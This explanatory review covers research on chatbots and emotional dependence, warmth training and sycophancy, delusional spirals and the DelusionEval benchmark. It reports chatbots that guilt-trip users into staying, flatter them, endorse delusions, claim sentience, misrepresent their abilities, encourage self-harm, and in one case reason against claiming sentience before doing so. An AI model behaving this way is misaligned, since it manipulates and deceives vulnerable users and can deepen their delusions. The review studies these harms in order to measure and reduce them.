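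Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot changes what people expect from humans. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. People also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

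### Constant availability and the lack of an ending

A chatbot's constant availability may make users more dependent on it. Shi, Fang and colleagues point out that people often need comfort late at night or just after an argument, when friends are asleep or are the people they argued with. A chatbot answers at once, and confiding in it carries little risk of embarrassment. But none of these trials varied availability alone, for instance by making the chatbot unavailable at night for half the participants.

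The closest evidence is correlational. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the other way round.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had stayed closely engaged with the chatbots had lower well-being, a link explained statistically mainly by their spending less time with other people in person. The link was very weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. The chatbots also may not have caused the lower well-being, since someone whose friends have moved away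 might both feel worse and talk to chatbots more.

Some users report struggling to stop using chatbots. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The largest theme was dependence and the displacement of relationships, followed by relapse and recovery. Because one forum was specifically for people who feel addicted, the posts can't show how common addiction is among chatbot users in general.

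In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) argue that relationships with companion chatbots lack natural endings. Friends move away, lose touch or die, but a chatbot can stay available indefinitely, so the user has to decide to leave. Some users feel guilty about leaving. One user of the companion app Replika worried about how to make sure that their AI could "go on without me". Knox and colleagues describe their account as speculative and offer it as hypotheses for others to test. Users' protests at the loss of GPT-4o suggest that it isn't obviously better for the company to impose an ending.

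The evidence about the end of a single conversation is firmer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a literature review, describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps used replies to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. These tactics increased engagement. An output-level safeguard could prevent such replies because the manipulation is visible in the text.

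### A month of ordinary conversation

The woman who would rather talk to her chatbot than go to her sister's birthday dinner has changed her mind about whom to turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues looked for this change by asking people whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, at the start and end of 28 days in which they talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
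|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Freely chosen | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This result has the same 981 participants, model and length as the MIT and OpenAI trial, so it isn't separate evidence. But it is important because nobody instructed the chatbot to act as a companion or give emotional support. The researchers also assigned the topics at random, so the topic probably caused the difference between personal and non-personal conversations. What people say they prefer may still differ from what they do when they are upset.

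In the same trial, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own topics, yet their preference moved furthest towards AI. Both can be true because the dependence scale measures only distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and most participants scored near the bottom of it throughout. A person can start taking problems to a chatbot instead of a friend without feeling distress when it is switched off, so a safeguard that detects only distress would miss that change.

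Daily chatbot use doesn't always become a lasting habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

### Does training for warmth make a model less truthful?

A warm chatbot might also give less safe answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models of different sizes, including GPT-4o. They had a model make the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained each of the five models on these replies and compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

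The warm versions made more mistakes. The gap was largest when users were sad or stated a false belief, as the table shows.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
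| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one responds with sympathy and tells him he is right.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, apart from the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those standard tests would have missed the problem. Telling the models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

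Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same public collection, leaving the replies unchanged in one version. Accuracy often fell just as far with the unchanged replies as with warm ones. One Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions dropped from 74% to 65% in both cases. They conclude that much of the damage came from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

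The point about small models is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models became at most slightly less accurate, and in some conditions they improved. All three were much larger than the models in the later study, and small models may lose more accuracy from any retraining.

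In the later study, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues built a second training set in which the tone depended on the task. It was direct about mathematics, firm about false beliefs and warm only in emotional support. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, all three models scored higher after this mixed training than after training for warmth throughout (42% against 27%, 51% against 22%, and 62% against 55%).

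So warmth and truthfulness don't have to conflict, but developers need to train for both deliberately. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) similarly found that ordinary warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, and that training on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users reduced the problem. Progress on flattery has been slower. Even after the mixed training, the Llama model sided with the user in about 90% of cases on the sycophancy test, down from 96%.

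Better training of this kind would make a warm chatbot more honest, but it might not reduce dependence. Users can grow attached to a chatbot that is kind and always right, and its accuracy might even lead them to trust it more. Making chatbots less affectionate is a different approach, and the month-long experiment with the dial offers some hope for it. People grew to like the distant versions more over the weeks and found them just as helpful as the affectionate ones. A developer could therefore reduce affection without losing much that users value in the long run, although a company that compares models by first impressions would miss this. But a chatbot can also be too cold. About 16% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the others.

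### Relief from loneliness, and how long it lasts

Companion chatbots can make people feel better. The best-known case for this is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). In one of its experiments, people rated their loneliness immediately before and after a 15-minute chat with a companion, a general assistant or a chatbot that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar. A test like this can show that a conversation brings relief, but not whether the relief lasts until the next day.

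In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a distant one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank with repeated use. At the end of the month, the two groups did not differ in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who had discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

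Fang and colleagues found that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the change could just as easily have been caused by the season or a holiday as by ChatGPT.

These averages come from the general population, and some people may still benefit a great deal, such as housebound people with nobody else to talk to at night. The evidence so far suggests that most people get brief relief but no lasting gain.

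### Does dependence grow with relational capability?

Kirk and colleagues found that users became most attached to chatbots that were moderately relationship-seeking, halfway between neutral and the maximum setting. Attachment was lower at the maximum, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. Making each generation of companions more affectionate would therefore not necessarily make it riskier than the last.

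Ordinary chatbots seem to be approaching the moderate setting of 0.5, where attachment peaked. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. If attachment follows the same pattern with commercial chatbots, a further rise in relationship-seeking would at first increase it.

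Beyond that point the experiment is a poor guide, because the dial made one model more affectionate without making it more skilled. A clumsy declaration of affection may put people off where a well-judged one would not. A more capable model could learn when a user wants closeness and when a joke would be better, and the drop at the top of the scale might then disappear. That is a guess, but the drop gives little reason to expect users to protect themselves by recoiling from better companions. Developers also choose how much affection a model expresses, and they could build a very capable one that expresses very little.

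### Can harmless replies add to dependence?

Most of the chatbot's replies in the MIT and OpenAI trial were the sort a safety team would approve. By an automated count, 23% of its messages in the text version reminded users of the value of human connection, and 15% suggested social activities. Both figures were higher than for the voice versions, yet text users scored slightly higher on dependence for the same amount of use. The trial did not test these messages separately, so they may have helped a little, but they weren't enough to make text the safer version.

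Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They rarely turned to AI for company. Most of them (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations. The researchers paid half of the participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day, and used a browser extension to block access.

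The people who stopped for two weeks became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the others and met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A filter would have no reason to block a recipe, but getting one from a chatbot can replace a phone call to a parent.

The effect is small, and mood and general well-being did not improve. The evidence is also weaker because participants knew which group they were in and more people dropped out of the one-day group. The effect concerns loneliness rather than emotional dependence, since most of these people weren't relying on ChatGPT for comfort. It is not known whether the extra loneliness later leads some of them to seek comfort from the chatbot.

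Still, the trial provides experimental evidence that useful, inoffensive replies can displace human contact. The reduction in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after the break ended, among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. It was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer before the trial, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so even light daily use would matter more the longer it continues.

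## How do chatbots reinforce delusions, and would truthful replies prevent it?

Experiments rarely include the people most at risk of delusions, so the most detailed evidence comes from conversations that had already gone wrong. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many belonged to a support group for such users. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

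About half of the logs involved a supposed scientific discovery, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half dwelt on the chatbot's supposed consciousness. Some spirals began harmlessly, including that of a user who was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. Another participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

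### What the chatbots wrote

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for things users or chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and score how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. A message received a label if its score for that label reached a cut-off, usually seven.

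Human raters then checked 560 of these decisions, with three raters for each. The model agreed with the majority 78% of the time. It rarely missed a label that applied, but it applied labels too freely, and the raters rejected 116 of the 299 it had given. The table shows the most common chatbot behaviours, along with romantic interest, and how often the raters confirmed each label.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Labels that raters confirmed |
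|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Wrote about awakening, consciousness or similar themes | 42% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 38% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
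| Expressed romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |

The samples in the last column are tiny, but they suggest some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Raters confirmed nearly all the labels for claims of sentience and romantic interest. They rejected most of the labels for grand significance, so its true share is probably well below 38%.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much more praise these 19 users received than anyone else. Chatbots also praise people who want help with a cover letter. The endorsed delusions are stronger evidence, because even if a quarter of those labels are wrong, the chatbots still endorsed a delusion in about one message in five.

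The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was at least 50% longer than after other messages.

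Comparing messages at the same relative point can't show whether affection kept people talking or long conversations led to romance. A message halfway through a thousand-message conversation always has more messages after it than one halfway through a ten-message chat, so the result would look the same in both cases.

Romance and talk of chatbot sentience also tended to appear together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were more than seven times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were nearly four times the usual level.

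### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots influence users' delusions as well as echoing them. A chatbot that only echoed a delusion might do little harm, because the user might have become just as deluded writing in a diary. The researchers built a statistical model of almost the same set of logs, which uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. The model fitted the logs much less well when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

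The table shows the four kinds of influence in the full model. The middle column gives the researchers' averages, converted into changes in the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

| Influence | Average effect on the odds | Turns until half the effect of a message fades |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
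| User on chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately, so its average was low. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies was the largest overall. Each time a language model writes a reply, it receives the earlier conversation, including its own statements, and tends to stay consistent with them. Once it has told a user that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics, that claim becomes part of the input for every later reply.

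Mehta and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot also needs to be able to take back what it has said, and a test of only its first reply to a delusion would not measure this ability. *DelusionEval* (2026) is one attempt to measure delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots.

The analysis shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but not that they cause them. Suppose a user has not slept for two nights and his messages grow stranger by the hour. The chatbot's replies might grow stranger too and predict his next message, even if he would have written it anyway. The labelling method could also exaggerate the links between messages. The labelling model was given the three previous messages along with the one it was labelling, so a delusion in an earlier message may have affected the label.

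### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. If it could, delusional spiraling would not require poor reasoning or mental illness.

The ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

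New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the man who suspects that his neighbours are reporting on him is wrong. Some true facts will still seem to support his suspicion, such as a neighbour standing at her window when he left for work. Others will count against it, such as a parcel company's logo on the grey van. In the researchers' simulations, any given fact has a 60% chance of supporting a belief if the belief is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each fact that supports the man's suspicion therefore multiplies its odds by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and each fact against it divides them by 1.5.

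A conversation in the model repeats four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to his current belief. If he is 70% sure that his neighbours are watching him, he says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
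4. The user updates his belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot's only objective is to agree with the last message. Even a truthful chatbot can mislead the man, as a simplified example shows. Suppose he starts out 50% confident in his suspicion, voices it in all 25 rounds, and hears only true facts. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports his suspicion in 40% of rounds. A flattering one reports a supporting fact whenever at least one of its two facts supports the suspicion. Both facts count against it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the flattering chatbot reports a supporting fact in the other 64% of rounds.

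| After 25 rounds | Impartial chatbot | Truthful but flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supporting the suspicion | 10 | 16 |
| Facts against it | 15 | 9 |
| Odds that the suspicion is true | 0.13 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| The man's belief that his neighbours are watching him | 12% | 94% |

The user's only error was to assume that the chatbot picked its facts at random. Those facts were true, and his arithmetic was correct.

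In the full model he sometimes voices the innocent explanation instead, and the chatbot then supports that. The surer he becomes of his suspicion, the more often he voices it and the more often the chatbot supports it, which creates the spiral. For a truthful chatbot that always flatters, the model's numbers imply a tipping point at about 71% confidence in his suspicion. The facts he hears tend to pull him back towards the truth below that level and push him further away above it. Someone who starts at 50% will often recover, but an unlucky run of facts can carry him past the tipping point.

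Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered and could invent facts. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

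They also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random rather than to please the user. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the flattering one at every level. So in the model, flattery does harm beyond that of false statements alone.

### Would truthful replies or a warning help?

Banning false statements reduced the number of delusional spirals in the simulations but did not eliminate them. Spirals still became more common as the chatbot flattered more often, because it could choose which facts to mention.

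The researchers then simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often it flatters from the pattern of its replies. Delusional spirals became much less common, but they still occurred more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range they became rarer again because constant flattery is easy to spot. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is therefore the most dangerous for a warned user, who has good reason to trust much of what it says.

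Warning users and restricting the chatbot to true statements did not solve the problem even together. A warned user was more vulnerable to a flattering chatbot that kept to the truth than to one that made things up, probably because facts selected to flatter look much like any others. A developer that eliminated invented facts but not the flattery could make the flattery harder to notice.

Two well-known users also continued to spiral into delusion after they eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, according to Chandra and colleagues. Eugene Torres, an accountant, had come to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

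Truthful replies would therefore help, but they wouldn't prevent every spiral. Similarly, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, GPT-4o could raise belief in a theory a little even when instructed to use only accurate arguments.

However, this result does not apply to every kind of truthfulness, because the chatbot in the model reports one fact per round and can't comment on the evidence as a whole. A real chatbot could tell the man that vans pass most houses several times a week and that nothing he has described points to surveillance. Checking each statement for accuracy would not guarantee such an answer. The chatbot would also have to give a fair account of the evidence, including the parts the user doesn't want to hear.

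### Do real people behave like the model?

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to guess the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The table shows four of the five versions of the chatbot.

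| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked, with no instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot in the third row was told to give only sequences that fitted both the person's guess and the true rule. For someone who guessed that the numbers go up by two, 8-10-12 was an accurate example of the true rule, but it did not help them find their mistake. People became more confident, but few found the rule, much as the mathematics predicts. The standard chatbot had nearly the same effect, although nobody had told it to agree.

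The task took about five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, which may have distorted the comparison. The experiment shows that selected examples can mislead ordinary people about a number puzzle, but it does not show that they can produce a delusion.

Several assumptions in Chandra and colleagues' model make spirals more likely than they are for most people. One is that the simulated user hears from nobody except the chatbot. A real man might have a sister who tells him that the van belongs to the plumber two doors down, and her facts would not depend on what he had just said. The model therefore best fits people who have already withdrawn from others, so emotional dependence on a chatbot could make a delusional spiral more likely.

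The simulated user also starts out undecided, but few people think there is a 50% chance that their neighbours are spying on them. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but does not change the overall pattern.

How often real chatbots flatter users is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that 50 to 70% of replies are sycophantic, based on a study of mathematical and medical questions. But as Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One*, models in that study gave up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake in only about 15% of cases. In the researchers' model, even that lower rate would put a user who expects impartial answers at some extra risk.

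The ideal reasoner differs most from a person with a delusion after becoming convinced, because he never stops responding to evidence. If his chatbot became impartial, he would gradually return to the truth. Someone with a delusion does not respond this way, and Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion directly is often ineffective. The model can explain how a person might become convinced of something false, but not why he would stay convinced after the flattery stopped. Truthful replies may therefore do more good early in a spiral than late in one.

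### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots cause it. Delusions have long featured new technology. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed a machine was influencing them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, a person who is becoming ill talks to a chatbot about it, and the chatbot becomes part of the delusion without having caused it.

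Records from the Nashville medical centre support part of this argument. Researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 patients, and found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reported a further 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots with neutral results.

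Unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to its user, supplying new details and reasons for a belief and adapting them to each objection. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that this makes the reported cases different from older delusions about technology. These cases also mostly involve delusions, with few of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts common in other psychoses. That could indicate a distinct condition or just reflect which cases reach journalists and doctors.

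Case reports show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's part. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot intensively. Her chat logs show that it encouraged her delusions, but she was also taking prescription stimulants and had recently lost sleep, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered after treatment with antipsychotics, then relapsed three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulants and continued her heavy chatbot use, so we can't tell which of these contributed to the relapse.

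Physical illness can also make it harder to tell what role a chatbot played. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia after a week of illness. Her parents found that she had sent thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier, and that it had suggested she had supernatural powers. The messages came before the other symptoms, but that alone does not make them the cause.

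Lack of sleep is especially hard to separate from chatbot use, since each can lead to the other. *Lost in Delusion* includes the case of a man with no earlier psychiatric problems who was severely short of sleep when he became ill. His conversations included more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes. If the chatbot kept him awake, it could have contributed to his illness even without saying anything false.

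The evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing illness is stronger. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania doctors attributed to drugs. A chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Whatever started the episode, a chatbot that contradicts a doctor could delay treatment.

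The Nashville study also found that 61% of the patients with chatbot-related psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). That would make them particularly vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with whatever explanation they suggest. But people in a first episode may also be younger and therefore more likely to use chatbots.

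The timing of the cases is less informative. Of the 28 patients, 24 came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the period they searched came after the release, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so wider use could explain the increase just as well as sycophancy.

Danish psychiatric records show a similar rise in notes about possible harm from chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. He also expects many cases have gone undetected. As PsyPost points out, doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbot use, and the patients might have become worse even without chatbots.

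None of this evidence shows what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach a medical journal, and people who volunteer their logs for a study of harm already believe they were harmed. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so their study can't show how many heavy users stay well. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

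Chatbots most likely worsen psychosis in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. They may occasionally trigger it in others, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Whether a chatbot started an illness may matter a great deal in the lawsuits against AI companies. It matters less for deciding whether safeguards are needed, because confirming a sick person's delusions can do harm even if the illness began without a chatbot.

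Better evidence will require knowing both what the chatbot wrote and when symptoms began. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) has announced a study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If the records are detailed enough, researchers could learn whether heavy chatbot use usually came before or after the first symptoms, although even a consistent order would not prove that one caused the other.

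## Do newer models reinforce delusions less, even in long conversations?

To test a new chatbot without putting anyone at risk, researchers can send it messages that a troubled user once sent to an old one. *DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, does this with conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Earlier tests of delusion reinforcement relied on invented conversations.

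### How the replay works

The researchers took 589 conversation excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs that Moore and colleagues had labelled for signs of delusional spirals. They chose excerpts that each clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies.

Suppose one of the stretches came from the man who keeps seeing the grey van. The test would run like this:

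1. The new model receives his first message and writes a reply.
2. Another model, GPT-5.1, decides whether that reply shows the behaviour in question, using the same scoring method as the study of the original logs.
3. The researchers set the new reply aside and put back what the original chatbot wrote, for example that three times is no coincidence.
4. The new model receives his next message, along with everything before it, and writes another reply.

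The new model therefore starts with the original chatbot's mistakes as if they were its own. The failure rates are likely to be far higher than in everyday use because these conversations had already gone wrong.

### OpenAI's models got worse before they got better

*DelusionEval* counts four kinds of reply as delusional: endorsing a delusion, claiming or implying sentience, misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, and writing about mystical themes such as awakening. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo gave such replies 32.3% of the time. The rate rose to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

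The table shows four of the 16 behaviours, as percentages of replies.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
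| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Most of the delusional replies it did give were about mystical themes, and some of those may have been harmless, but others clearly weren't. When a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 answered that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 mini answered the same message by saying it had no feelings in the human sense.

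GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions about one-thirtieth as often as GPT-4o, though the exact ratio is uncertain because GPT-5.4 failed in only a handful of replies. The other three factors in the formula for total harm would together have to grow thirtyfold to cancel this drop, and none of the persuasion experiments suggests that a single reply has become nearly that much more powerful. Expressions of romantic interest fell by a factor of only 2.4. If people now have 2.4 times as many such conversations with chatbots, the increase has already cancelled that improvement.

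By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions about equally often. But the share of replies that expressed romance or friendship, or claimed a unique connection with the user, rose from 13.6% with Haiku to 27.0% with Opus. Opus is also a much larger model, so we can't tell whether the newer version or the larger size caused the rise. Either way, a chatbot can become more affectionate, which matters for emotional dependence, even if its safeguards against delusion don't weaken.

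Google's safeguards against reinforcing delusions improved in its leading model but weakened in a cheaper one. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it expressed romantic interest just as often. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, up from 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Larger models weren't necessarily safer either. The larger of the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, endorsed delusions about twice as often as the smaller one. But the smaller model discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, so a model that endorses delusions less often can still fail to help people in danger.

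Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this made little difference. In one case, a user who loved the chatbot said she wanted to travel the world telling people about it. The large Qwen model's reasoning treated her love as a shared piece of fiction and included a reminder not to claim to be sentient. The model then answered in character as a being of pure love.

### How far to trust the scores

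*DelusionEval* is better at comparing models than at measuring exactly how often they fail. GPT-5.1 labels the replies, and in earlier checks its labels matched the majority of human raters about 80% of the time. Agreement was moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An error that affected every model equally would leave their order unchanged, but GPT-5.1 is an OpenAI model and might be more lenient towards replies that resemble its own. Some labels also apply to harmless replies. For example, the smallest GPT-5.4 model congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety, and this counted towards its sycophancy score.

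The original conversations are a poor baseline for judging newer models. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 85% of the original replies, but GPT-4o did so in only 37% when the researchers reran it on the same messages. The researchers had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. It is fairer to compare replays with each other.

Part of that gap may also come from features of ChatGPT that the replay lacks, such as memory of earlier conversations. If so, the test underestimates the danger of the real product. The anonymised names could have the same effect, because they sometimes look out of place in a casual chat and may help a model detect that it is being tested.

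### When the model writes both good and bad replies itself

A cautious model might have kept these conversations from going so wrong. In *Lost in Delusion*, each model talks to a simulated user for 16 turns, and its own replies stay in the conversation. The researchers based 30 simulated users on 40 reported cases and ran two matching conversations for each user, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion.

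Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Among models that anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% and three smaller ones in 53 to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in *DelusionEval*, at about 12%. The two tests define failure differently, but the gap may also mean that the model is worse at recovering from another chatbot's mistakes than at avoiding such mistakes itself.

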